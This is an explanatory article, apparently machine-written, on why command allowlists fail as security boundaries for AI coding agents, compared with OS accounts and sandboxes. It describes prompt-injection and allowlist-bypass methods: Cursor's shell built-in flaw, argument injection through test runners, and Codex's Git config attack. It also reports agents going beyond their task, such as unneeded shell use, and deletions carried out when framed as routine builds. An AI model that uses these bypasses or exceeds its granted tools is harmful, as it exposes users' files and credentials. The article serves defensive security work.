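# Command allowlists and operating-system identity as security boundaries for AI agents

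## How an agent's command becomes an action of the operating system

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that acts on the model's output. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Coding agents, which edit programs and run tests on a developer's machine, are the best-known kind. Other agents administer servers, answer email or operate office software.

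Since a model may request something harmful, many products restrict the commands its agent can run. A common method is a command allowlist, which lists the commands the agent may run without asking anyone. A denylist lists the commands it may not run. The operating system has neither list and decides what a process may do by its OS identity, the account under which the process runs. This is a user ID on Linux and macOS and a security identifier on Windows. The agent's account usually also owns other workloads (programs or jobs on the system, such as an editor or a nightly backup), along with their files and their credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a service.

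An agent's command therefore goes through two checks. The harness compares the command with an allowlist, and then the kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the account running the command with the owner of any file or process the command tries to act on. Only the kernel checks many of the things a command can do once the harness has allowed it.

### One request, from model to kernel

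Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a failing test. The model reads some source files and then produces a tool call that names the shell tool and gives the project's test command as its argument. The tool call is only text, so the command has not run yet. The harness parses the call and checks whether the command is on the allowlist. If it were not, the harness would refuse it or show the developer an approval prompt. Here the test runner is on the list, so the harness allows the command and does not consult the list again.

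The harness now requests a new process from the kernel. On Linux this takes two system calls. The first creates a child process as a copy of the harness, and the second replaces the program in the child with the test runner. According to *credentials(7)*, the Linux manual page on process identity, the child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and the ID that marks the owner of the process stays the same when the program is replaced. The test runner therefore runs as the developer.

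It then loads the project's test files, which are programs that can open other files, start further programs or connect to a server. Each of these steps reaches the kernel as a system call, and the kernel checks it against the developer's account. The harness doesn't check these steps because they aren't tool calls.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) places many of the serious failures of coding harnesses at this lower level. Some programs look harmless on an allowlist but have options that start a shell. A changed search path can make an approved name lead to a different program. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file, can redirect a path between the check and the use. The paper concludes that checks belong where the system resolves pathnames, starts processes and opens connections.

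They also tested two common substitutes on 252 cases. A filter that matched forbidden text patterns stopped 43.9 percent of the attacks and blocked no legitimate requests. A small language model used as a judge stopped every attack but also blocked 98.3 percent of the legitimate requests. They designed a competing guard, so their figures deserve some caution. The bypasses themselves are old and well understood, regardless of the exact percentages.

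### Why a harness must expect wrong requests

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the material, which the model then follows. They can be in a web page, a bug report or a file in a downloaded project. They can also come from an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. In an early warning cited by Hegelich and colleagues, Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

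An attacker who uses prompt injection needs no access to the machine. The undated blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that the hostile text only has to influence a process that can already run code. Coding agents routinely read local files and make web requests, and an injected instruction can combine the two to steal a file's contents.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested how often an agent with tools behaves unsafely. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running pipeline scripts. Goel ran each scenario ten times without defences. The agent followed instructions planted in project files in 90 percent of runs. It behaved unsafely in every run of two other scenarios, one with secrets in the environment and one with a script that sent secrets out. In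 a scenario that needed only the file tools, it used the shell in 40 percent of runs.

Ten runs of one model, now old, don't establish a rate that applies to current products. The shell result is still useful because, unlike the injection scenario, it needed no attacker. Goel's threat model describes agents as "benign but fallible". A harness designer has to plan for wrong requests whatever their cause, much as an operating system designer plans for programs that may be faulty or hostile.

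### What the account allows

A Linux process has four user IDs. *credentials(7)* distinguishes the real ID, which identifies the owner of the process, from the effective ID, which governs access to resources such as shared memory. The filesystem ID, normally equal to the effective ID, governs access to files, and the saved ID lets certain privileged programs switch between two identities. For the test runner in the example, all four are the developer's ID, and none of them shows that a model chose the command.

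When a process opens a file on a Unix-like system, the kernel compares the process's user and group IDs with the file's owner and group, then applies one of three sets of permissions: the owner's, the group's or everyone else's. Windows works similarly. A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's access token, which contains the user's security identifier.

The design is older than either system. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described a machine that sends the identifier of a "principal" with each request to memory and looks for that identifier on a list attached to the data. They defined a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and the unit of accountability. Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that systems of this type group processes into principals such as user accounts, because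 administrators have to be able to list the principals and reason about them. At the time, they knew of no such system that treated individual processes as separate subjects.

An agent running under a person's account therefore has a great deal of ambient authority, meaning power that comes with the account's identity without being granted for the task. Goel includes credentials in the environment, the right to execute programs, network access and the ability to change stored data. Hegelich and colleagues describe a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to an unclassified Pentagon network. Over two months, the agent sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

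Ambient authority also extends to the other processes of the same account, and here the defaults are generous:

- A process can send signals to its neighbours, including the signal that ends them at once. It can also lower their scheduling priority.
- Parents pass environment variables, named text values that often include access tokens, to every child they start. On Linux a process can normally also read the starting environment of a neighbour that is not its child (tests on three coding agents, described later, measured this kind of access).
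- The debugging interface of the kernel lets one process read and alter the memory of another.
- Many programs load settings from files in the home directory when they start. A process that can write to such a file can cause another program to run code later. The agent's own allowlist may be in one of these files.

Linux has several ways to limit what one process can do to another. The Yama security module can restrict a process to debugging its own descendants, but it doesn't stop the process from reading other processes' environments. A program can mark itself as closed to inspection, which prevents ordinary users from debugging it or reading its environment. Another option hides other users' processes, but it doesn't hide a user's processes from each other. A process namespace gives a group of processes its own process list, so a program inside has no process ID it can use to signal a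 process outside.

Restricting access to files and network connections takes other tools. A sandbox, as the term is used here, restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach, and is enforced from outside the program. *Your coding agent has your keys* describes Landlock, a Linux facility that lets an unprivileged process give up access to files, and on newer kernels to TCP ports, for itself and its children. Seccomp filters system calls, but according to the kernel's documentation it is not a complete sandbox. On macOS, Seatbelt profiles restrict both files and network destinations. These facilities supplement the account check with the per-process control that Miller and colleagues found lacking in 2003, but this control is optional and someone has to apply it to the agent.

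### When a command list limits effects

The US Air Force faced a related problem in 1972 because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with the references authorized for its user. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to be analyzed and tested completely.

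GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, was the cautionary example. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that restriction turned off. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse fully.

An allowlist inside a harness meets the same conditions poorly. It checks a command only before it starts, not what the command does afterwards. The account that runs the commands often also owns the harness and its settings, so a permitted command may be able to rewrite the list. The harness also has to reproduce the shell's grammar to predict what a line of shell text will do. The kernel, by contrast, checks the account on every file access. But a modern kernel is vastly larger than GCOS III, and a flaw in it can undo every boundary it enforces. Anderson also considered giving each user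 a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, under a small control program.

The limits of a list can be put exactly. Let u be an OS identity, and let A(u) be the set of everything that a process running as u may do: the files it may read or change, the processes it may signal, the connections it may open, and the remote actions for which it can obtain a credential. For a permitted tool t, let E(t, u) be the set of actions that t can perform when it runs as u, over all arguments that the model might supply. Then, by definition,

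E(t, u) ⊆ A(u).

An allowlist L gives the agent the union of these sets,

R(L, u) = ⋃ E(t, u), over all t in L.

Suppose L contains a tool c that can run arbitrary code. For any action a in A(u), some program running as u can perform a, and c can run that program, so a is in E(c, u). Therefore E(c, u) = A(u), and so R(L, u) = A(u). Removing other tools from L does not change R(L, u) as long as c stays.

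A model can also combine tools to run code it has written, even if no single tool would let it. For example, one tool might write files in the workspace, the folder in which the user lets the agent work, and another might run the project's tests. The first tool runs no code and the second takes no code as an argument, but when the model calls them in sequence, the second runs whatever the model wrote with the first. Goel lists such chains, in which no single call is unsafe, as a separate risk category.

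A list does limit the agent's direct effects when every permitted tool has limited effects for every argument, in every state that the other tools can create. Tools that return the status of a numbered job or fetch one of five fixed reports meet this condition. Anderson accepted the same exception in 1972, when a query system could be secure on the machines of the day if it checked all references to the database and its users could not do general programming with it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) was more guarded, writing that restricting users to such facilities reduces the threat without eliminating it, since they can still probe for flaws with nonsense parameters and unexpected interruptions.

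Coding agents rarely meet the condition because they work by running interpreters, build tools, package managers and tests, all of which execute code that the agent can write or download. A sandbox replaces A(u) with a smaller set. By the same proof, arbitrary code can then reach everything in that set but nothing outside it.

The proof deals with what is possible, and a list does still make accidents less likely. An allowlist also has an advantage over a denylist. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access on permission because an omission then tends to produce a refusal, which someone notices. But they also discuss systems whose only controls guard against mistakes, and conclude that "it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provide any security".

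### Confinement and the confused deputy

The proof covers only what the agent's own processes do. Other programs also act at the request of these processes, sometimes under a different identity. Two older papers explain why this is hard to control.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers how to stop a borrowed program from passing on a customer's private data. The program could leak the data by writing a file in its owner's directory, leaving a temporary file for the owner to find, or sending a message to another process. It could also encode the data in its bill, in the pattern of its file locks or in the load it puts on the machine. A complete ban on calling other programs would prevent these leaks, but Lampson judged it impractical. The workable rule is transitivity, which requires that any program called by a confined program also be confined, unless the customer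 trusts it.

Child processes satisfy this rule if they inherit the sandbox, but services outside it do not. Goel's example is an agent in a sandboxed container that is allowed to trigger a deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs elsewhere with production credentials, so the agent gets the effect of those credentials without holding them.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information.

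Hardy then considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. It could reject names in its own home directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the list of rejected names would need a new entry whenever someone added another. Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

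Hardy argued that the fault arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not indicate which one applied to a given request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both designates a file and authorizes access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the output using that capability instead of its own permission over the billing file.

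Hegelich and colleagues apply the analysis to coding agents, which serve two masters, the user and the most recently retrieved text. An outsider names a file, and the agent uses its own authority to read it. The same problem arises one level down with daemons, background services that run under their own identity and do work for other programs. A daemon that accepts requests through a local socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine, can get the caller's user ID from the kernel. If the agent runs under the user's account, it has the same ID as the user, so the daemon has no basis for treating them differently.

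### Six boundaries and a worked example

A remedy can start from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and means fewer programs need an audit afterwards. Applying the principle to an agent takes several mechanisms, because each covers one kind of access. In the table, egress means network traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs.

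| Boundary | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Private files of other accounts; signals to their processes; their memory and environment | Files open to every account; the network; daemons that accept any local caller |
| File sandbox | Folders that a process and its children can read or change | Signals and connections; later use of permitted files by other programs |
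| Process namespace | Processes that the agent can see and signal | Files and connections |
| Network rule | Destinations for egress | Local files and processes; data sent to a permitted destination |
| Local socket check | Accounts that may send requests to a daemon | Whatever the daemon does, under its own identity, for a caller it accepts |
| Remote credential | Actions that an outside service accepts | The local machine; use of the credential by any process that obtains a copy |

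An invented example with round numbers shows how the boundaries add up. An agent and a deployment job run on one Linux server under a shared account. The agent's task is to fix a fault in one code repository, and its allowlist has four commands, one of which is the test runner. The account reaches the following:

- 10 folders: the agent's workspace, 6 other repositories, 2 private folders of the deployment job and 1 folder of logs that every account can read.
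- 5 processes, of which 2 belong to the agent and 3 to the deployment job.
- 20 network destinations. The task needs 2 of them, a code server and a package registry.
- 10 remote permissions. The agent's token can change 7 repositories on the code server, and a token in the environment of the deployment job can release software to 3 production services.

The total is 45, but the task needs only 6. Deleting every command except the test runner from the allowlist doesn't change the total. The administrator then makes four changes, one after another.

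| Arrangement | Folders | Processes | Destinations | Remote permissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account with allowlist | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Agent gets its own account | 8 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 37 |
| File sandbox around the workspace | 1 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 30 |
| Network rule for two destinations | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Token limited to one repository | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Giving the agent a new account, as Microsoft has done with agent accounts in Windows, puts the deployment job's folders, processes and token out of the agent's reach. The agent can still reach the 6 other repositories because, in this example, its account belongs to the group that shares them. The file sandbox blocks access to those repositories and to the logs. The network rule removes 18 destinations but none of the 7 remote permissions, because the code server is one of the two destinations that remain.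 Only a narrower token reduces those permissions.

The count gives every resource equal weight, although some matter more than others. Most administrators would give up control over the 18 destinations sooner than over the 3 production services, which the separate account protects. If the administrator had kept the shared account and added only a file sandbox that leaves information about running processes readable, the total would be 36, and the agent could still read the release token from the deployment job's environment.

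A network rule alone would stop the agent from connecting to the release service, but the agent could still edit the scripts of the deployment job, which runs outside the rule. The resulting total of 24 would therefore make the rule look more effective than it is.

Even under the last arrangement, the agent can do harm. An injected instruction can make it send the workspace's contents to the code server or put a fault into the one repository it may change. If the deployment job later fetches that repository and runs its code under the job's account, the code can access the same 2 folders, 3 processes and 3 production services that the agent's separate account cannot.

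## Cursor and other coding agents that approve commands by name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can run terminal commands. In 2025, users who did not want to approve each command could turn on automatic running and write an allowlist. Cursor ran the listed commands without asking and was supposed to ask before running any others. In January 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-22708) that could let an agent under this setting run an attacker's code even if the allowlist was empty.

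### How shell built-ins got past the list

Most commands start a separate program, but the shell runs a few itself. These built-ins include those that set and remove the environment variables that later programs inherit.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two checks in Cursor, the user's allowlist and an evaluator on Cursor's servers that checked whether a command was an actual executable. The evaluator marked the shell built-ins as safe, so Cursor ran them without a prompt even if they weren't on the allowlist.

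A typical attack had two steps. First, text planted in a web page or document led the agent to set an environment variable, without a prompt to the user. Later, the agent ran a familiar Git command, such as one that lists a repository's branches. Git, the version-control program, used that variable to choose the program that displays its output, so it started the attacker's program instead. If the user had put Git on the allowlist, this step needed no approval either. If not, the prompt showed only the harmless-looking Git command.

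Some variants worked in one step. In one, the agent combined a built-in with a redirection, which tells the shell to write text to a file. Cursor's filter detected no file-writing command, but the shell added the attacker's line to a settings file that every new terminal session runs. In another variant, the shell treated part of an argument as code.

In 2020, the security company Elttam published ways to run code through environment variables. Lisichkin argues that these posed little threat at the time because an attacker who could set several variables on someone's machine usually had simpler options. An agent that follows injected text changes this because it sets the variables for the attacker.

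### Cursor's response

Pillar reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor acknowledged it that month, and in September called it a "systemic issue" and said two major initiatives were under way. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a US government database entry dated 14 January 2026 that rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. In an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

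Cursor now asks for approval when its server-side parser cannot classify a command. This replaces permission by default with refusal by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. The change keeps unrecognised built-ins from running without approval, but an approved program still reads whatever environment and settings it finds.

This was the third published bypass of Cursor's list in six months. The first, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), used command substitution, in which the shell runs one command and inserts its output into another. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes the second, which affected versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0 and used brace expansion, a shorthand that the shell expands into several words. In both cases, Cursor's checker and the shell interpreted the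 same line differently.

Cursor had never promised that the allowlist would provide much protection. By October 2025, the company had stated in its documentation that it did "not consider it to be a security control". Cursor's *Agent Security* now describes the approval settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Still, a user who switches from automatically approving every command to approving only those on a list will reasonably expect unlisted commands to wait for approval.

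Cursor had meanwhile chosen to build a sandbox instead of an extremely granular allowlist. *Agent Sandboxing*, its announcement of the macOS sandbox in version 2.0, explained that broad allowlist entries, even for a seemingly benign file-search tool, gave agents more permissions than desired. Sandboxed commands could read most of the disk, but they could write only to the workspace and a temporary folder and had no network access by default.

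The sandbox turned the allowlist into a list of exemptions. Cursor's later documentation says that listed commands "skip sandbox restrictions and run immediately", while unlisted commands can run without approval inside the sandbox. One user complained in the forum post *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* that the list had become useless because it no longer blocked anything in the workspace, but a badly chosen entry still lets a command run without the sandbox's protection.

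The same is true of the mode that Cursor has recommended since May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, calls on the allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox when they can, and a small language model reviews the rest. Cursor warns that this model can wrongly allow or block calls.

### Why a name does not determine an effect

A command's effect depends on the program its name leads to, its arguments, the environment it inherits, and the files it reads, including settings and scripts. An allowlist of names checks, at most, which program runs.

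Arguments alone can defeat such a list. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reported attacks on three popular agents, which the security company did not name because their makers were still working on fixes. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running code on someone else's machine. Each attack needed a single prompt:

- The first agent could run a project's unit tests without approval. The test tool had an option to run the tests through another program, and the attacker named a shell.
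- The second agent filtered out well-known dangerous options and asked before creating files. But the filter had no rules for two of the permitted tools. One could write a file through its output options, and the other could pass that file to an interpreter.
- The third agent offered the model a search tool with a field for the search term, and built the command itself. The attacker supplied a search term that looked like an option, and the search program treated it as one.

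Many of these systems start programs directly, without a shell, which stops attackers from chaining commands with shell operators. Argument injection still works because the approved program interprets its own options. For the third kind of design, Trail of Bits recommends a separator that tells the program to treat everything after it as data. This prevents a search term from being read as an option, but it doesn't help if the agent may choose the options itself. For that reason, the company prioritizes sandboxing and considers lists of safe commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed".

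An attacker can also defeat an allowlist through the environment or files. CVE-2026-22708 used the environment, while a flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, combined command arguments with a configuration file. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, explains that Codex had a built-in list of safe commands that ran outside the sandbox and without approval. The list included the Git subcommand that displays a commit, but that subcommand has options that control the output text and write it to a file. An injected instruction could use these options to replace the repository's settings with text that named a program for comparing files. The next time someone asked to see the changes, Git ran that program with that person's full privileges.

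Codex did ask for approval when the same agent tried to download something from the web, because the download tool was not on the list. Fogel argues that the sandbox and the approval prompt both relied on the list, so one wrong entry disabled both.

Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. The first reviewers could not reproduce it because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else would then stop the attack. OpenAI patched the flaw in version 0.95.0 on 4 February, and Pillar published the details on 20 July.

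Finally, an approved program can start other programs that the harness never checks, such as the ones a build tool runs when it follows a project's build file. Each of these other programs has its own values of n, a, e and s.

### The same limit in sudo and restricted shells

Unix administrators had this problem long before AI agents existed. The program sudo lets chosen users run chosen commands with another account's privileges, usually the administrator's. *Sudo in Linux* (Steve T, 2008), a mailing list post, quotes the sudo manual's warning that once sudo starts a program, "that program is free to do whatever it pleases", including running other programs. Editors, mail programs and programs for paging through long text commonly let users open a shell.

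Excluding dangerous commands by name fails too. Lucas (2013) pointed out in *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes* that a user can copy a forbidden program to a new location and run the copy. Copying also defeated rules that stopped particular programs from starting others. Lucas suggested instead that no program should be able to start another unless the administrator had listed it as an exception.

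Even that rule didn't always work, because sudo enforced it by replacing library functions inside the program, which some systems and programs don't allow. Todd Miller (2004), sudo's maintainer, had announced another approach, in which sudo would trace the commands that a program started and apply the policy to them too. This approach needed support from the operating system, which on Linux meant a modified kernel.

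Restricted shells are another precedent. Bash's restricted mode prevents users from changing the search path and several other variables, and from redirecting output into files. These rules cover much of what CVE-2026-22708 exploited. But users can escape the restrictions through any permitted program that can start an ordinary shell, so the administrator has to examine every program on the list.

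An agent's allowlist is a weaker boundary than sudo's. A user whose command is missing from sudo's list doesn't get the administrator's privileges, because the kernel keeps the two accounts apart. An agent normally has the user's privileges from the start, and only the harness stops it from using them.

### How widespread the failures are

Three surveys in 2026 tested whether these were isolated mistakes. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, published *GuardFall* on 30 June. It covered eleven open-source agents that run shell commands. The researchers found each agent's command-checking code and fed it five kinds of disguised or unexpected commands. Four kinds exploited the way the shell rewrites text before running it, and the fifth used ordinary tools with destructive options. They then ran live attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, hiding instructions in build files, documentation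 and the replies of MCP servers.

| Check on commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden patterns in the raw text | Hermes Agent, opencode, Goose | All five kinds passed Hermes; 16 of 16 cases passed opencode; 22 of 23 passed Goose |
| Patterns applied after splitting the text into words | Cline (optional check), Roo Code | 2 of 13 cases passed Cline; 4 of 18 passed Roo Code |
| No automatic check, only a person's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
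| Container around every command | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host protected by default; exposed in a documented local mode |
| Five-step evaluation of the command | Continue | 0 of 21 cases ran without permission |

Adversa's headline figure of ten exploitable agents out of eleven combines quite different results. The two container designs protected the host until someone turned the container off. The three agents without an automatic check relied on a person to review commands, and the attacks worked only when that person wasn't doing so. Only five agents had a text check that failed while working as designed, and two of those stopped most of the cases. The attacks also required the model to issue the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a plain request to delete files but often carried out the same deletion when it appeared to be part of a routine build.

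Hermes checked the raw text of commands against thirty forbidden patterns. In the survey's strongest result, Adversa found that adding more patterns would not have helped, because the shell changed the text after the check.

The second survey, *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), collected 1,709 denylists that developers had written for their own projects. The lists contained 13,332 rules and came from public repositories of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode users. A language model read each command's documentation and proposed ways to perform seven file operations, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Chen and Lin then ran every proposal in a sandbox to see whether it had the expected effect. To test reading, for example, they put a random marker in a file and checked whether it appeared in the output.

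Of the lists that blocked one way of performing an operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent left another way open, depending on the operation. To block an operation completely, a list would have needed an average of 217 more commands for reading, 97 for writing and 54 for deletion. These figures are for a standard Debian Linux installation, and the true numbers are probably higher because the model will have missed some commands.

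Chen and Lin also found that less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that the people who wrote the lists didn't know about them. Commands that could do several things were missing more often than commands with one use, perhaps because developers needed them for ordinary work. Of the commands whose short help pages mentioned the operation, 40.1 percent were bypasses, compared with 5.7 percent of the others. The researchers had expected the opposite, that many of the missing commands would have hidden abilities.

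The study has two limitations. It infers what developers wanted to block from what their denylists do block, so it counts a developer who blocked one command only to prevent a common mistake as having failed. Also, a command missing from a denylist does not necessarily run, because most agents then ask the user for approval. Chen and Lin reply that users approve 93 percent of such requests, a figure they take from Anthropic. The approval prompt is therefore a weak second defence, though it still makes an attack harder.

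Even professional maintainers can overlook a risky command. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of interpreters, package managers and shells that a user's allowlist may not approve silently. Chen and Lin found that this list omitted a text-processing language that comes with every Unix system and can start a shell, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

*Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), the third survey, was a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference and includes closed products. It described at least 81 vulnerability reports that the speakers had sent to the makers of coding agents. Of these, 26 concerned commands that bypassed approval, in 16 products including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. Another 43 concerned access to protected files, and 13 were escapes from sandboxes. Every type of flaw appeared in many agents. Only 18 of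 the reports had received a catalogue number, so a product may have few published flaws because its vendor publishes few.

The count shows that separate companies made the same mistakes, but not how common such flaws are in the average product, since the speakers went looking for them. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a review for the security company NCC Group, reached a similar conclusion about Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and attributed the shared mistakes to similar designs. The review lists ten flaws that bypassed permission prompts, nine of them in Claude Code. Most came from commands that were supposed to be read-only but could write or execute something, or from text injected into a command's arguments.

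Plaskett also describes the permission models as hard to understand. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the result also depends on the sandbox setting. At the time of the May 2026 review, the sandbox was off by default in the command-line version of Claude Code and on by default in Cursor's desktop version. Codex separates what the agent can technically do from when it has to ask. The same allowlist may therefore give quite different protection in different products.

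### Whether better parsing would be enough

Based on its survey, Adversa recommends Continue's five-step command evaluator as a model for other agents. The evaluator splits a command into the words the shell will use, looks for variables the shell will replace, and applies the same checks to commands nested inside the line. It then looks for text being passed to an interpreter and compares the command with a list of destructive ones. Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild the design in two days.

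The design is clearly better than matching raw text. In the live tests, Continue's editor extension either blocked each of the 24 attack commands or asked the user to approve it. But the command-line version has an automatic mode that runs commands without asking for that approval. In that mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and Continue blocked only the other six. So most of the extension's success depended on the user reading the prompt and refusing.

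These prompts are frequent because many harmless commands also contain variables or nested commands. Adversa acknowledges that the interruptions lead people to turn on automatic approval. It also reports that the evaluator misses some nested commands inside quotation marks and many destructive options of ordinary tools. Adversa is therefore too generous when it calls the design the only sound defence for an agent working directly on a developer's machine.

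Parsing commands before checking them can also fail. Google's Gemini CLI converted commands for PowerShell, a Windows shell, into a syntax tree and compared every command in the tree with the allowlist. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that a bug made the agent start a different shell and compare only the beginning of the line, so anything could follow an approved command. After Google fixed this, calls to PowerShell's programming functions still bypassed the allowlist check because the parser did not class them as commands. Plaskett reports a similar mismatch in Codex, where the checker misread a PowerShell marker that changes how the rest of a line is interpreted.

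Even if a parser made no mistakes and the harness reset the environment before each command, the harness could determine n, a and e exactly for every program the shell starts, but it would still not control s, because a coding agent's job is to change files. In one of Adversa's demonstrations, an agent ran a project's tests and the project's build file deleted the user's cloud credentials. The command line contained only an ordinary request to run the tests. A checker could read the build file too, but that file can call scripts, which can load libraries or download code. No procedure can decide in general what an arbitrary program will do, so the checker must eventually refuse useful programs or allow some whose effects it cannot determine.

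Parsing can work when the harness limits which parts of a command the agent controls. For example, a tool can accept only a search term and a folder, while the harness supplies a fixed program, fixed options, a clean environment and a separator before the search term. This leaves little uncertainty about what the command will do. Trail of Bits rates such dedicated tools as significantly better than a list of approved commands, but less safe than a sandbox.

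### What lists are good for

Lists are still useful in the many cases where nobody is attacking. An agent that misunderstands a task will normally try to delete a directory with the obvious command, and a rule against that command will stop it. The 217 alternatives that Chen and Lin counted matter mainly when someone is attacking. But an agent whose command fails may look for another way to reach the same goal.

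Allowlists also reduce the number of approval prompts. People soon stop reading the prompts if every command needs approval, so a list lets routine commands run and keeps the prompts for unusual ones. Sandboxing can also reduce prompts. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped for approval 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones.

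The best argument for lists is that the text of a command can reveal a purpose that the kernel cannot detect. OpenAI (2026) described in May how it runs Codex internally. Its rules let the agent view code reviews and inspect a server cluster without approval, and can block other commands or send them for review. The kernel may be unable to distinguish inspecting a cluster from deleting part of it, because both can use the same program, network connection and credential. OpenAI also keeps logs of prompts, approvals and tool results, which help its security staff work out why an agent did something unusual.

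A sandbox and a network policy limit the agent's other commands, but the approved commands run outside the sandbox. The rules in OpenAI's example check only how a command begins, so someone has to make sure that no later option makes an inspection command do something else, as happened with Git. Where the server supports it, a read-only credential is a safer way to restrict the agent to viewing, because it applies to every program that uses it.

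### Why NVIDIA enforces limits in the operating system

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, gives two main reasons for placing controls below the application. Coding agents run arbitrary code by design, and the application cannot observe or restrict a process once it has started. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to call a forbidden one. A sandbox enforced by the operating system covers both tools, however the second one was started.

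The team considers three limits mandatory. The agent's processes may connect only to known destinations, may not write outside the workspace, and may not change the agent's configuration files, even those inside the workspace. The last rule addresses the kind of mistake behind the Codex flaw, in which a harmless-looking command changed settings that another program later used outside the sandbox. NVIDIA regards blocking individual commands as redundant when such limits are in place, though possibly useful as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured.

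Adversa objects that a container only changes where the damage happens, because an attacker has no need to escape if the developer's real repository and credentials are inside. A container doesn't protect what is inside it, which is why NVIDIA also recommends giving the agent only the credentials it needs for the current task. But a command checker doesn't protect those files from an approved program either, and a sandbox at least protects everything outside it.

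NVIDIA names two weaknesses of its own approach. Most sandboxes share the host's kernel and any flaws in it, so the team recommends a virtual machine where possible. Many products also sandbox only shell commands, while their file-editing and search tools, startup scripts and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox under the application's own checks.

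## Tests of where three coding agents check access

NVIDIA points out that many products sandbox only shell commands and leave control of their other tools to the application. Documentation often leaves unclear whether a check that blocks an agent in one tool also applies in the next. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ring-0 by Default* with thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Many of the checks applied to only one tool, so an agent could often get the forbidden effect another way.

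In the study, Li and colleagues checked coding agents for counterparts of 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks, such as process isolation and disk quotas. They found none for 65 of the mechanisms. The title refers to Ring 0, the most privileged mode of a processor, in which the kernel runs. This is a metaphor, since a coding agent runs as an ordinary user. It means that the agent has no internal level with fewer privileges, so a request from the user and a sentence in a downloaded file can both lead to actions with the user's full authority.

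Most of the 116 verdicts are based on documentation and source code. The experiments tested 25 of them, mainly where documentation could not show whether code or only a written instruction enforced a limit. Sixteen held, seven needed more detail, and two changed because the products had a weak mechanism where the analysis had found none.

### Scripted runs and real models

Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. Li and colleagues connected Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. They gave each task on the command line, so there was no interactive screen. They tested three permission modes separately. Default mode keeps the product's usual checks, edits mode approves file edits in advance, and bypass mode skips approval.

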